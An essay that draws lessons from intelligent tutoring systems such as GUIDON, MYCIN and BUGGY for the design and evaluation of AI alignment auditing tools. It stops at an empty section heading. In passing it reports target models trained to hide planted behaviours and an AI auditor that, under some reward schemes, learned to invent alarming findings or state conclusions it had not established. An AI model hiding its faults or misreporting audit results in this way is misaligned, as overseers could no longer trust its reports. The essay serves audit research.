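# What Research on Intelligent Tutoring Systems Implies for the Design of AI Auditing Tools

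## Tutoring systems, model audits and the problem they share

An intelligent tutoring system is a computer program that teaches a skill, follows the learner's steps and adapts to an estimate of what the learner knows. Researchers have built such programs since the early 1970s for subjects including algebra, physics, database queries and the repair of military electronics. An alignment audit is a newer activity in which a person or an AI agent examines an AI model for hidden or undesired behaviour, often before a company releases the model.

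Designers of tutoring systems and designers of AI auditing tools both have to judge something that nobody can observe directly. They need to know whether a student has learned algebra or has only got through the exercises, or whether a tool gives auditors a true picture of a model or only the impression of one. Tutoring researchers have worked on their version of this problem for five decades, and their successes and failures may be useful to people who build audit tools.

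### What a tutoring system does

The first intelligent tutoring program, SCHOLAR (1970), held a typed conversation with students about the geography of South America. *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson, 1997) explains that in most later programs, the student instead solves problems on the screen while the program coaches. Such a program has four parts: a place to work on the problem, expert knowledge to compare the student's work against, a record of what the student seems to know, and rules for choosing when and how to help.

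VanLehn, in *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems*, describes tutoring as two loops. The outer loop chooses the next problem. The inner loop runs once for every step the student takes towards a solution, such as a line of algebra or a voltage measurement on a faulty circuit. Programs that mark only the final answer lack the inner loop, and VanLehn does not count them as intelligent tutoring systems.

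Within the inner loop the program can give feedback and hints. Andes, a tutor for college physics, colours a correct step green and an incorrect one red. A student who is stuck can ask for a series of hints. In one of VanLehn's examples the student must draw an arrow showing an elevator's acceleration. The first hint only points out that the elevator is slowing down. The second gives the general rule that a slowing object accelerates in the direction opposite to its velocity, and the third applies the rule to this elevator, which is moving down and so accelerates upward. The last hint tells the student to draw the arrow straight up. The early hints reveal little so that students do most of the thinking themselves, although some click straight through to the last one.

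Each step is also evidence for the student model, the system's running estimate of what a learner knows and gets wrong. Inferring what a student knows from a step is harder than marking it, because different knowledge can lead to the same correct answer. VanLehn points out that a student who writes x = 4 for the problem 3(x − 3) = 3 may have multiplied out the bracket, divided both sides by three, or tried 1, 2, 3 and 4 until one of them worked. Wrong steps are ambiguous too, because if a step depends on three pieces of knowledge, lacking any one of them is enough to block it.

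Many systems use the student model to decide when a learner can move on. A mastery check lets learners advance only when test evidence shows that they have acquired a skill. For instance, the algebra tutor that Corbett and colleagues helped to build updates the probability that the student knows each rule of algebra as the student works (a method called knowledge tracing), and keeps setting problems until every probability in the section is close to 1.

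These programs can teach well. VanLehn later reviewed the research on human tutoring in *What Do Human Tutors Do?* and concluded that human tutors and one class of tutoring systems behave quite similarly and are about equally effective.

### What an auditor does

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment auditing as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. Its examples include a model that defers to users when it should not and a model with a secret loyalty to a country. The model being investigated is the target model, and the person or AI agent investigating it is the auditor.

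An audit tool is software that gives the auditor evidence about the target. Some tools use only the target's inputs and outputs. With these, an auditor can write the opening words of the target's reply and let the target continue, or have the target write the user's next message instead of its own. Others read or alter the target's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input. A sparse autoencoder, for example, breaks activations down into features, which researchers label with short descriptions. An activation oracle is a second AI model trained to answer plain-language questions about the target's activations. These tools give the auditor sample replies, feature labels or an oracle's answers, and the auditor still has to work out what they imply about the target.

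The true causes of a model's behaviour are mostly unknown, as *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) observes, so usually nobody can check an explanation against them. One way round this is the auditing game, in which the organisers train a known behaviour into a model (a planted behaviour) and score auditors on whether they find it. In a real audit nobody has planted anything, so an auditor who finds nothing wrong cannot easily tell whether the model is well behaved or the search was poor.

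Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that independent auditors are becoming a key part of plans for controlling the most advanced AI, but that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The amount of evidence is also a problem. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR into a hack that involved a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). METR's small team used AI to help read them, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and had doubts afterwards about whether the AI's answers were truthful.

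### Two ways the fields correspond

In the first correspondence, the auditor is the learner, the target model is the subject matter and the audit tool is the tutor. On this view, a good tool leaves the auditor with more accurate beliefs about the target. Part of this idea has a history in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to their users. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) treats tutoring systems as early attempts at software that explains and instructs. *Methods and Standards for Research on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Hoffman and Clancey, 2021) argues that tutoring research had already uncovered many of the challenges that explainable AI now faces. Clancey knew that research first-hand, having built GUIDON, a tutor for medical students, decades earlier.

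This first correspondence includes GUIDON, whose history concerns the gap between having expert rules and being able to teach them. It also includes the tests that researchers gave to users of the LISP and algebra tutors outside the tutors themselves, students' habit of using hints as answers, and the trials in which students' sense of having learned did not match their scores. On the AI side, it includes the experiments on whether explanations help people predict a model, and the recent work in which AI models teach people about the models themselves.

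The tutoring system whose subject is closest to auditing is SHERLOCK, which taught US Air Force technicians to find faults in a test station that was itself used to find faults in F-15 electronics. Corbett and colleagues report that novices who practised with it for 20 to 25 hours raised their scores by about 35% and nearly caught up with experienced technicians, while a comparison group of novices did not improve significantly. The result is encouraging, but SHERLOCK taught a general skill through many practice faults, whereas most audit tools supply evidence about one model to an auditor who must already have the skill.

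The second correspondence reverses the roles, so the target model is the student with a hidden error and the auditor is the teacher who must diagnose it. Suppose a student rewrites 2 + 3x = 20 as 5x = 20. An experienced teacher recognises that the student added the 2 and the 3 before dealing with the multiplication, and can predict that the same student will rewrite 4 + 2x = 18 as 6x = 18. If the student does something else, the diagnosis was probably wrong. An auditor can test a theory about a model in the same way, by using it to predict what the model will do with a new input.

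BUGGY, a system that diagnoses errors by predicting the next answer, is relevant to this second correspondence, and so are the geometry students who gave right answers for wrong reasons. Auditing games involve both correspondences, because the auditor has to learn from a tool while diagnosing a target.

Corbett and colleagues write that by 1997 the tutoring field's early enthusiasm for diagnosing misconceptions had faded. Students' errors were less stable than researchers had assumed. A student who got stuck might improvise one wrong move one day and a different one the next week. An influential study had also found that feedback aimed at a student's particular error worked no better than teaching the correct method again. Auditors may likewise overestimate stability if they see a model give a strange reply once and take it for a settled trait. The finding about reteaching applies less well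 to auditing, because a teacher can sometimes help a student without diagnosing the error, while an auditor's job is to make the diagnosis.

### Felt and measured understanding

Felt understanding is how well people say or believe they understand something. Measured understanding is how well they do on a task that requires understanding it, scored against known answers.

Tutoring researchers needed the distinction because a student can finish every problem with the program's help and still learn little. Corbett and colleagues therefore hold that evaluation must ultimately measure how well students solve problems on their own, outside the tutor. A test taken after the tutor or tool has been removed is called an unaided test. The field was slow to act on this principle. At the two international conferences on tutoring systems held in 1992 and 1996, only a quarter of the non-invited papers included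 any empirical evaluation, and about one in forty compared students' performance with that of students taught in some other way.

For audits, the most useful measure of understanding so far is the prediction test, in which someone predicts what a system will do on new or altered inputs. The interpretability literature calls this simulatability. For example, Karvonen and colleagues found that Google's model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. One explanation was that the function's parameter names, "max" and "min", caused the error. Someone who understood this explanation could have predicted that neutral names would remove the error. When the researchers changed the names to "a" and "b", it appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

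An invented example shows how felt understanding can be high when a test finds no measured understanding. An auditor uses a tool whose output indicates that a model rejects loan applications because of how applicants describe their jobs. The auditor finds this convincing and rates the explanation 6 out of 7. The auditor then reads 20 new applications, of which the model approves half, and predicts the model's decision on each. Ten predictions are right, the number expected from random guessing.

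Now suppose that a better tool raises the score to 16. The tool's uplift is the six extra correct predictions the auditor makes with it, compared with using no tool. If the organisers then take the tool away, set 20 new applications and see the score fall back to 10, the auditor was reading answers off the tool and had learned nothing lasting about the model. This may not matter in a job where the auditor always has the tool. But tools make mistakes, and an auditor who doesn't understand the model independently will have trouble noticing them.

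Real experiments have produced results similar to the invented one. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify curves, using heat maps meant to show which part of each curve determined the classification. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. People with fully accurate heat maps averaged 69%, but the averages were only 54% for those whose heat maps overlapped the true area by 70%, and 53% for those whose heat maps overlapped it by 55%. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with their prediction accuracy only in the group with fully accurate heat maps. This may be partly because, when nearly everyone in a group is guessing, there is little real difference in skill for the ratings to reflect.

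In the same experiment, some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used, which suggests that the prediction test measures only part of understanding. An auditor usually has to write down what is wrong with a model, so a good prediction score may not be enough.

People's sense that they understand a system also has some value. In *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), people's ratings of how predictable a system seemed helped forecast how accurately they predicted it. General satisfaction seems to be a weaker guide. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), it correlated only weakly with test performance, and people reported being satisfied with "placebic" explanations, which look like explanations but give the reader nothing to use. So it is reasonable to ask auditors what they think of a tool, as long as somebody also tests the auditors.

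### Limits of the comparison

Students rarely conceal their errors on purpose, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues trained their target models not to disclose the planted behaviour, because a capable model might hide its faults. Unlike schools, most audits have no answer key. Many auditors are now AI agents, and nobody knows how far findings about human learners apply to them. An AI agent's "felt" understanding can only mean the understanding it reports, and those reports can be empty. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, found that under some simple reward schemes their AI auditor learned to invent alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. No known trial has tested an audit tool designed on tutoring principles. The design rules that follow are therefore inferences from one field to another, and each needs testing on auditors.

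## GUIDON: an expert system that could show its rules but not teach them

In the 1970s researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that diagnosed serious infections and recommended antibiotics. MYCIN was an expert system, meaning its makers interviewed specialists and wrote what they learned as if-then rules. It did well in formal evaluations and could print the rules behind its conclusions, so the rules looked like ready-made teaching material. William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, wrote his doctoral thesis on a tutor for medical students. Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, dates the first working version of this tutor, GUIDON, to early 1979.

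MYCIN's explanations were accurate because they showed the rules the program had just applied. Auditors of modern AI models rarely get accurate explanations. Clancey was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student.

### How the rules worked

MYCIN has about 450 rules, according to Clancey's *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring*. One of them applies when the patient has meningitis, the meningitis is bacterial, no organisms are visible in a stained sample, and the patient has serious burns. MYCIN then adds evidence, with a strength of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, that the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* might be a cause.

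MYCIN reasoned backwards from a goal. To find out which organisms might be responsible for an infection, it collected the rules that could identify one and checked whether each rule's conditions were met. If it didn't know whether a condition was met, finding out became a new goal, which it pursued by applying other rules or asking the doctor.

A doctor using MYCIN could respond to a prompt by typing WHY. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981; published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 1983) reproduces a consultation in which the doctor does this when prompted to say whether the patient is a "compromised host", a person with weakened defences against infection. The response is that the answer will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. A second WHY produces the response that this will help determine whether the patient has received corticosteroids,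 and a third produces a rule under which steroids are evidence for three kinds of bacteria. Each response correctly gives the next link in the chain of rules that MYCIN was following.

### How GUIDON followed a student

In a GUIDON session, the student played the consultant. The program described a patient, and the student asked for more facts and proposed causes. MYCIN had already solved the case, so GUIDON had a record of every rule MYCIN had tried and could compare the student's hypothesis with what MYCIN would conclude from the same facts.

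GUIDON's student model was an overlay, which treats the student's knowledge as a subset of the expert program's rules. In one example, the student suggested three organisms, including *Pseudomonas*. MYCIN's rules about burns, low white blood cell counts and infections caught in hospital all supported *Pseudomonas* in this case. The last two rules also supported *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*, which the student had not mentioned. GUIDON inferred that the student had probably considered the burns and overlooked the other evidence, then asked which facts suggested *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*.

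About 200 separate rules governed the teaching. Because they contained no medical knowledge, Clancey could replace MYCIN's knowledge with knowledge from a structural engineering program. After about an hour of adjustments, GUIDON was generating questions about the shape of a floor section.

Clancey also set a demanding criterion for success. Students had learned MYCIN's methods if they asked for the relevant data and drew appropriate conclusions in new and difficult cases.

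### What the rules left out

One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. The rule doesn't include the reason: the drug is deposited in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN could make the right decision without this information, but Clancey argues that a doctor needs it to know when to break the rule. Discoloured teeth may be acceptable if the infection might kill the child.

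The rules also left the method of diagnosis implicit. One rule suggests the bacterium *Diplococcus pneumoniae* when an adult with bacterial meningitis is an alcoholic. MYCIN checked for meningitis first, then whether it was bacterial, and only then considered particular organisms. This strategy of working from the general to the specific is worth teaching. The rule checks age before alcoholism for a different reason, to keep the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. The rule doesn't state either purpose. Clancey and Letsinger add in *NEOMYCIN* that MYCIN contained no statement that *Diplococcus* is a bacterium.

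In other places the order had no purpose. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so its questions jumped from neurosurgery to crowded housing to alcohol. If a student had asked why the question about housing came before the one about alcohol, the accurate answer would have been that the first belonged to rule 533 and the second to rule 535, which would have taught the student nothing about medicine.

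These gaps sometimes made GUIDON reject good reasoning. In a dialogue that Clancey calls pivotal, a student proposes *Neisseria meningitidis* and gives the patient's age, 34, as a reason. GUIDON replies that the age is not evidence for this conclusion, although one of MYCIN's rules links *Neisseria* to patients between 15 and 55. MYCIN has not yet established the rule's other conditions, so it has drawn no conclusion, and GUIDON treats the student's idea as unfounded. The rules did not distinguish between age as the real evidence for a conclusion, as in the *Neisseria* rule, and age as a condition that only screened out children, as in the alcoholism rule.

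Clancey bases his argument on dialogues like this one and on close study of the rules. He explains convincingly why MYCIN's explanations were incomplete, but he does not compare the test scores of students taught in different ways, so his work does not measure how much less students learned as a result.

### Clancey's analysis and NEOMYCIN

Clancey's 1983 article sorts the missing knowledge into three kinds: strategy, structure and support. For the rule about steroids, support is the medical reason for it: steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection. Structure is the set of categories that connects the rule to others. Taking steroids is one of several conditions that make someone a compromised host, and the bacteria in the rule belong to the unusual causes of meningitis. Strategy is the plan that would bring the rule to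 mind, which here is to look for facts that widen the range of possible causes.

Printing more of the reasoning would not have solved the problem. Clancey observes that an explanation of the tetracycline rule can continue in finer steps down to the theory of chemical bonds. People are satisfied much earlier, when an explanation connects with something they already understand. He wrote a small program that restated 40 of MYCIN's meningitis rules as steps in the usual course of an infection. Its explanation of the alcoholism rule was that alcoholics can inhale throat secretions, which carry bacteria to the lungs, and that their defences are weaker.

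This explanation is easier to learn from than the rule, but MYCIN did not use any of it to reach a diagnosis. Physicians may not use it either. When Clancey's group asked them to justify rules they followed, they often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. MYCIN's printouts were faithful traces, or records of the steps that produced a decision. The account of alcoholism and infection was instead a teachable explanation, which gives a learner what they need to handle the next case.

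In NEOMYCIN, the redesigned program of 1981, Clancey and Reed Letsinger moved the diagnostic strategy out of the medical rules and into "meta-rules" that mention no disease. When two possible diagnoses differ in some feature, such as how far each disease spreads through the body, one meta-rule directs the program to ask a question that will distinguish them. Clancey and Letsinger put the medical facts into a hierarchy of diseases and several sets of rules for causes and evidence. NEOMYCIN also covered more diseases, because a student who sees a patient with a headache and fever has to consider causes other than meningitis.

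The redesign changed how the program reasoned as well as how it described its reasoning. To determine whether a patient had leukaemia, NEOMYCIN first asked whether the patient was a compromised host, a broader question that an experienced doctor might also begin with. A faithful trace of that step is also a useful lesson in diagnosis. In preliminary runs, NEOMYCIN reached results comparable to MYCIN's with fewer questions.

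Clancey acknowledges that the order of the meta-rules contained another unstated strategy. The medical reasons were still text stored beside the rules, and the program did not reason with them. The work was also slow, because Clancey needed many hours with the people who wrote the rules to find out what each condition was for.

An auditor has fewer options. Nobody wrote the rules of a neural network, so the auditor cannot ask an author what they are for. The auditor also usually cannot rebuild the target model to make it easier to explain. If an audit tool adds a plausible reason for the target's behaviour, that reason may have played no part in producing it.

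### The same problem in explainable AI

Three decades later Clancey joined a much larger attempt to make AI explain itself, the explainable AI programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran from 2017 to 2021. The programme was meant to help users "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, as Clancey quotes its purpose in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*. Clancey and Robert Hoffman belonged to a small group within the programme whose job was to present psychological models of explanation to the AI researchers. The same group produced the literature review by Mueller and colleagues, and in 2021 Clancey and Hoffman published their comparison of the programme with tutoring research.

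Clancey (2019) had set out some of his concerns halfway through the programme, in a talk to a panel on human factors. He asked whether the new methods produced understandable and useful explanations, and said the answer depends on what the user is doing, which the programme had not considered in its first, exploratory phase. Someone who must act within seconds needs a different explanation from someone who can question the program for days or weeks. The same is true of audits, where one person may have moments to decide whether to stop an AI agent and another may have a month to examine a model before release.

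He recommended two methods from his work at NASA. One was to experiment with prototypes to find out what people need to understand, and the other was to simulate the whole working environment, including the people in it, before building the final system. He cited the Boeing 737 Max 8 as an example of why this matters. He argued that adding an explanation module would not have prevented its crashes, because the failures lay in how the aircraft's makers and regulators designed, certified and taught the automation.

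The criticism closely resembles what Clancey had written about GUIDON. In 1981 he warned that one cannot "slap an interactive front end" onto a good AI program and expect it to teach. In 2019 he told the panel that explanation is not just a module and must be part of the design of the whole work system. In both cases, developers had started with what the machine could report and considered its users' needs only later. Clancey said he did not intend the talk as a criticism of DARPA's programme, and he was describing only its early phase, so his remarks are not a verdict on its final results.

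### Separate tests for faithfulness and usefulness

GUIDON's history suggests that an explanation's faithfulness to the target model and its usefulness to the auditor are separate properties, so designers of audit tools should test for each.

A tester can check whether an explanation is faithful by changing whatever it names as a cause and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. For MYCIN, this could mean deleting the rule about burns and running the case again to see whether the evidence for *Pseudomonas* falls. Testing whether the explanation is useful means measuring how much it improves an auditor's performance in an auditing game or a prediction test.

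MYCIN's answer about rule numbers would pass the first test but fail the second, as would a complete list of a neural network's activations.

Even an accurate trace can mislead through its wording. As MYCIN grew, its developers came to use "significance" to mean both evidence of an infection and the absence of contamination in a sample. This did not harm MYCIN's decisions, but a reader who assumed only one meaning would have misunderstood some of the rules. The feature labels of a sparse autoencoder could mislead in the same way, so a tester should check that the label fits all the inputs on which the feature is active, as well as that the feature affects the output.

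A critic could reply that an audit needs faithfulness first, because a teachable but false account is worse than none. Teachers can sometimes tolerate a false account. Clancey reports that medical students had long learned to link low glucose in the spinal fluid to bacterial meningitis by imagining bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists had discredited this explanation, but it still helped students remember a correct rule. Teachers could tolerate it because the students were learning to diagnose, and their answers could be checked.

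An auditor studies the mechanism itself, usually without an answer key. A convincing but false explanation of why a model behaves well could lead the auditor to approve the model and stop looking. An auditor with no explanation would at least know the question was still open. The experiment by Baer and colleagues gives this reply some support, because people with partly inaccurate heat maps predicted the simulated AI little better than chance.

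The reply is right about the order of the tests. A developer should establish that an explanation is faithful before giving it to auditors, and should withdraw an unfaithful one even if they like it. But a tool that passes this test still needs to be tested with auditors. MYCIN's explanations would have passed easily, although they left out most of what a student needed.

Clancey later thought of an exercise that would have combined the two concerns. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993), he writes that with hindsight he would have begun by giving medical students MYCIN itself. After some cases that showed what the program could do, he would have challenged them to find new cases in the clinic that it got wrong and to explain why. Students would have had to understand both the medicine and the program, and each new case would have tested their explanation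 against MYCIN's actual behaviour. He did not run the exercise, but it closely resembles an audit.

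## BUGGY: diagnosing a hidden error by predicting the next answer

The exercise that Clancey imagined for MYCIN resembles BUGGY, a computer game that already existed in 1977. In the game, trainee teachers questioned a simulated pupil who had a hidden error in arithmetic. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes the game, the theory behind it and a small trial. A better-known article by John Seely Brown and Richard Burton followed in 1978.

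GUIDON's student model could represent only the rules a student lacked. BUGGY could also represent a wrong method a pupil followed faithfully, which is closer to what an auditor looks for in an AI model.

### How a bug produces wrong answers

Brown and colleagues had met a boy whose teacher believed for much of the school year that his errors were random. In one word problem, he had to add 2975 miles and 1828 miles, and he answered 3191 instead of 4803. Whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the 1 he should have carried and forgot the other digit. Working from right to left, he wrote 1 for 5 + 8, 9 for 7 + 2, 1 for 9 + 8, and 3 for 2 + 1. The teacher saw only the final answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too. He made the same mistake in multiplication, where he wrote 4 for 8 × 6.

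To capture errors like this, Brown and colleagues represented a skill as a network of smaller procedures that use one another. The network for subtraction includes procedures for lining up the numbers, working through the columns, borrowing, and recalling facts such as 9 − 4 = 5. A bug is a faulty version of one of these procedures. The program can replace a correct procedure with a faulty one and then do subtraction exactly as a pupil with that bug would. Because several skills can share a procedure, one bug can cause errors in all of them, as it did for the boy.

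The most frequent subtraction bug in a table compiled by Langley, Wogulis and Ohlsson (1989), in *Rules and Principles in Cognitive Diagnosis*, is to take the smaller digit in each column from the larger, whichever is on top. For 81 − 38, a pupil with this bug takes 1 from 8 to get 7 and 3 from 8 to get 5, writing 57 instead of 43. For 15300 − 9522, the pupil writes 14222 instead of 5778. But the method gives the correct answer, 134, for 345 − 211, because the larger digit is already on top in every column. The pupil could get full marks on a page of such problems, and the teacher would see no sign of the bug.

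To diagnose a pupil's error, the computer searches for the bug, or combination of bugs, that reproduces all of the pupil's answers, including the correct ones. It works through the pupil's problems with each candidate in turn and keeps those that match. A later program, DEBUGGY, automated the analysis of real pupils' tests. VanLehn (1987) reports in *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* that researchers used it on data from thousands of pupils and observed 76 subtraction bugs.

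Brown and VanLehn (1980) explain in *Repair Theory* that saying a pupil has a bug means predicting both which problems the pupil will get wrong and the exact digits of the wrong answers. A vague diagnosis, such as "has trouble with borrowing", does not meet this high standard of evidence because it makes no such prediction.

### Problems that separate two bugs

A wrong answer can fit more than one bug. Brown and colleagues give the example of Max, who answers 253 to the problem 437 − 284. His teacher tells him he borrowed from the 4 and forgot to reduce it to 3. Max doesn't understand, because he never borrowed and instead subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column. He decides he must be stupid, and his teacher comes to agree after the advice has no effect.

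The two bugs give the same answer here by coincidence. In the middle column, Max calculates 8 − 3, while a pupil who borrowed would calculate 13 − 8, and both make 5. The teacher could have found the right explanation by setting a problem on which the bugs give different answers.

| Problem | Correct answer | Smaller digit from larger | Borrowing without reducing the next column |
|---|---|---|---|
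| 345 − 211 | 134 | 134 | 134 |
| 437 − 284 | 153 | 253 | 253 |
| 62 − 44 | 18 | 22 | 28 |

A teacher could set many problems like 345 − 211 without learning anything about either bug. The answer to 437 − 284 reveals an error, but the teacher needs the answer to 62 − 44 to tell which bug caused it.

Sometimes no such problem exists. Brown and colleagues describe two misunderstandings of carrying that always produce the same answers. In one, the pupil counts the carries and writes the total at the left of the answer. In the other, the pupil puts each carried digit beside the next digit of the top number instead of adding it. So a teacher could predict every answer correctly and still be wrong about what the pupil was thinking.

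### The game

BUGGY begins by showing one of the simulated pupil's wrong answers. In a session that Brown and colleagues reproduce, the first was 17 + 5 = 13. The trainees then asked the pupil to solve 18 + 6 and 43 + 79, and it answered 15 and 23. They decided that when a column came to more than nine, the pupil added the two digits of the total. In 17 + 5, 7 + 5 makes 12, 1 + 2 makes 3, and the pupil writes the 3 after the 1. Their theory fitted all three answers.

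The trainees then pressed a key to say that they had found the bug. The program prompted them to describe it in words and gave them up to five new problems to answer as the pupil would. It accepted a diagnosis only if all five predictions were right. The description did not affect the result, since no program at the time could interpret it.

The first test problem was 21 + 39. The trainees' theory gave 51, but the pupil's answer was 15. The trainees went back to asking questions, tried larger numbers, and saw the pupil answer 21 for 51 + 1707. The pupil was adding up all the digits, whatever column they were in. The trainees passed the test with this theory.

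BUGGY tried to include three test problems that the pupil would get wrong and two that the pupil would get right, so trainees also had to know when the bug would have no effect. The designers considered calculating which problems would best separate the remaining possibilities, but they dropped the idea because it was slow and a simple routine that chose varied problems already worked surprisingly well.

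Another trainee's mistake shows why test problems should vary. When one of the numbers was a single digit, the simulated pupil attached it to the end of the other number, so 23 + 6 became 236. The trainee had tried only sums with the single digit at the bottom, and concluded that the pupil wrote the bottom number after the top one. The game then set 8 + 12. The trainee predicted 812, but the pupil answered 128. The earlier answers had fit both the trainee's theory and the correct one. Brown and colleagues recommend differential diagnosis, which means always considering at least two explanations and choosing tests that would give different results under each.

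The trainees' written descriptions were often hard to use. One trainee wrote that the pupil "does not like zero in the bottom", but the bug was to answer zero whenever the bottom digit was zero. A reader could not reliably reproduce the pupil's answers from that description.

In a present-day auditing game, a planted behaviour takes the place of the bug. Auditors have to find that behaviour, whereas BUGGY tested whether trainees could predict the pupil's answers. BUGGY's pupil also followed one fixed rule and, unlike some target models, never tried to hide it.

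### What the trainees learned

Brown and colleagues tried the game with 24 undergraduates who were training to be teachers at Lesley College. The students worked in pairs for about an hour and a half, and most pairs tackled at least six bugs. Each student took a ten-item written test before and after playing. Each item showed four sums with a pupil's answers. In seven items a single bug explained all four answers, and in the other three the errors were random. The test had two versions, which half the students took in one order and half in the other. No student's final test included a bug they had met in the game.

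Across all the students, correct diagnoses of the seven patterned items rose from 55 of 168 (33%) to 75 (45%). Diagnoses that the pupil's answers contradicted fell from 27 to 13. Both changes were statistically significant, though the first was only barely so.

These are modest gains from a short session. The trial had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second test of the same kind. The students still failed to diagnose more than half of the patterned items.

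The random items are relevant to auditors, who can report faults that do not exist. The students correctly called these errors random 9 times out of 72 before the game and 13 times after it. But the number of patterns they proposed that explained only some of the errors also rose, from 15 to 22. Neither change was statistically significant. Brown and colleagues suggest that the game made students more sensitive to patterns. It may also have made some of them see patterns that were not there, although part of the increase could be because they skipped fewer items the second time.

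All 24 students said they had gained something valuable. Many wrote that they now appreciated how logical a child's wrong method could be. This may well be a useful lesson for a teacher, but we can't tell from the unanimous approval how many bugs the students still could not find.

### Pupils whose errors kept changing

Many real pupils lacked the perfect consistency of BUGGY's simulated pupil. VanLehn gives figures from one study of American schoolchildren, in which stable bugs explained the errors of 49% of third-graders, 27% of fourth-graders and 13% of fifth-graders. Another 19%, 39% and 60% had no bugs, which leaves 32%, 34% and 27% who fitted neither description. By the fifth grade, only about a third of the children who still had difficulties had a stable bug.

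Pupils who had the same bug throughout a test often had it again two days later, and a few kept it for six months. Other pupils switched bugs in the middle of a test.

Repair theory explains how this can happen. Brown and VanLehn propose that a pupil who has learned only part of a procedure will reach a step that seems impossible, such as taking 1 from 0. They call this an impasse. A computer program might stop there, but the pupil improvises a way to continue, called a repair.

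The textbooks in VanLehn's study introduced borrowing only with two-column problems, in which the next column to the left is also the leftmost. A pupil could therefore learn to borrow only from a column that is both. In VanLehn's example, 365 − 109, no column is both, so the pupil gets stuck and can repair the procedure in three ways. Borrowing from the leftmost column gives 166, borrowing from the next column gives the correct answer, 256, and skipping the step so that neither column is reduced gives 266. VanLehn reproduces a test on which one child used all three repairs. Brown and VanLehn had predicted this kind of switching between repairs before anyone had observed it, which is good evidence for their theory.

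In this example, the child's errors varied, but the gap in the child's knowledge stayed the same. A teacher looking for a single bug would find none and might blame carelessness. An auditor could make a similar mistake with a model that fails in several ways under the same conditions. Identifying those conditions may be more useful than explaining each failure separately.

In *Mis-generalization* (1984), Sleeman offers a rival explanation of the switching. He suggests that pupils infer several rules from the same worked example and move between them. A pupil who sees 3X = 6 become X = 6/3 might infer that one divides the right-hand number by the left-hand number, or that one divides the larger number by the smaller. For an equation such as 6X = 3, the first rule gives the correct answer, 1/2, and the second gives 2. Sleeman accepts that his account and repair theory may each apply in different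 situations.

Lists of known errors were also less general than researchers had hoped. Sleeman's catalogue of algebra errors explained most of the difficulties of 15-year-olds, but failed to explain a high proportion of the errors made by 24 pupils aged 14. In 1990, Payne and Squibb found that error rules from one school did not generally recur in others. Langley and colleagues add that compiling a list of errors for each new subject requires extensive study. An auditor can draw ideas from a catalogue of faults found in earlier models, but a new model may well have faults that are not in it.

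A simpler theory could explain much of the same data. Young and O'Shea (1981) modelled subtraction as a set of rules and produced errors by leaving rules out or adding rules from other kinds of arithmetic. Their model accounted for about two-thirds of the errors in a set of more than 1,500 problems, not counting slips in basic number facts. So a detailed catalogue of bugs was not always necessary to explain a pupil's errors.

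### Whether a diagnosis helps the pupil

Knowing a pupil's bug is useful to a teacher only if it leads to better teaching. Sleeman, Kelly and colleagues (1989), in *Studies of diagnosis and remediation with high school algebra students*, tested whether it does. Some human tutors identified a pupil's error and explained why it was wrong. Others ignored the type of error and taught the correct method again. According to the summary in Nicolson (1992), *Diagnosis can Help in Intelligent Tutoring*, both groups did better than pupils who received no extra help, but neither did better than the other. Sleeman and colleagues concluded that, for this kind of rule-based teaching, an intelligent tutoring system would have no advantage over simpler educational software.

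John Self, another tutoring researcher, gave designers a piece of advice that fits this result: do not diagnose what you cannot treat.

Nicolson's own experiment had a different outcome. He had built an arithmetic program, SUMIT, with diagnostic messages that he could turn on or off. He divided a class of nine-year-olds into two groups matched on a subtraction test, and each child used one version of the program for two half-hour sessions. When a child made an error, the diagnostic version showed a short message about the likely cause, such as a reminder to add in the carried 1. The other version showed "Bad luck, please try again", and explained the correct method if the child asked for help or made three errors on a problem.

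The diagnostic group eliminated significantly more bugs. Its average score also rose more, by 0.75 standard deviations compared with 0.30, but this difference was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit went to a few children who started with low scores, one of whom went from 5 out of 30 to 30 out of 30.

Nicolson offers several reasons why his result differed from the earlier one. His messages were brief, whereas the human tutors' explanations were long and took time away from teaching the correct method. He had also based the messages on errors that children had made with an earlier version of the program. The diagnostic group may also have benefited from getting specific help immediately, while the other group normally had to ask for it or make more errors first. The experiment cannot separate the value of the diagnosis from the value of quick help. It shows that diagnosis can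 sometimes be worthwhile, but because it covered only one class in one school, it does not overturn the finding of Sleeman and colleagues.

### Two rules for audit tools

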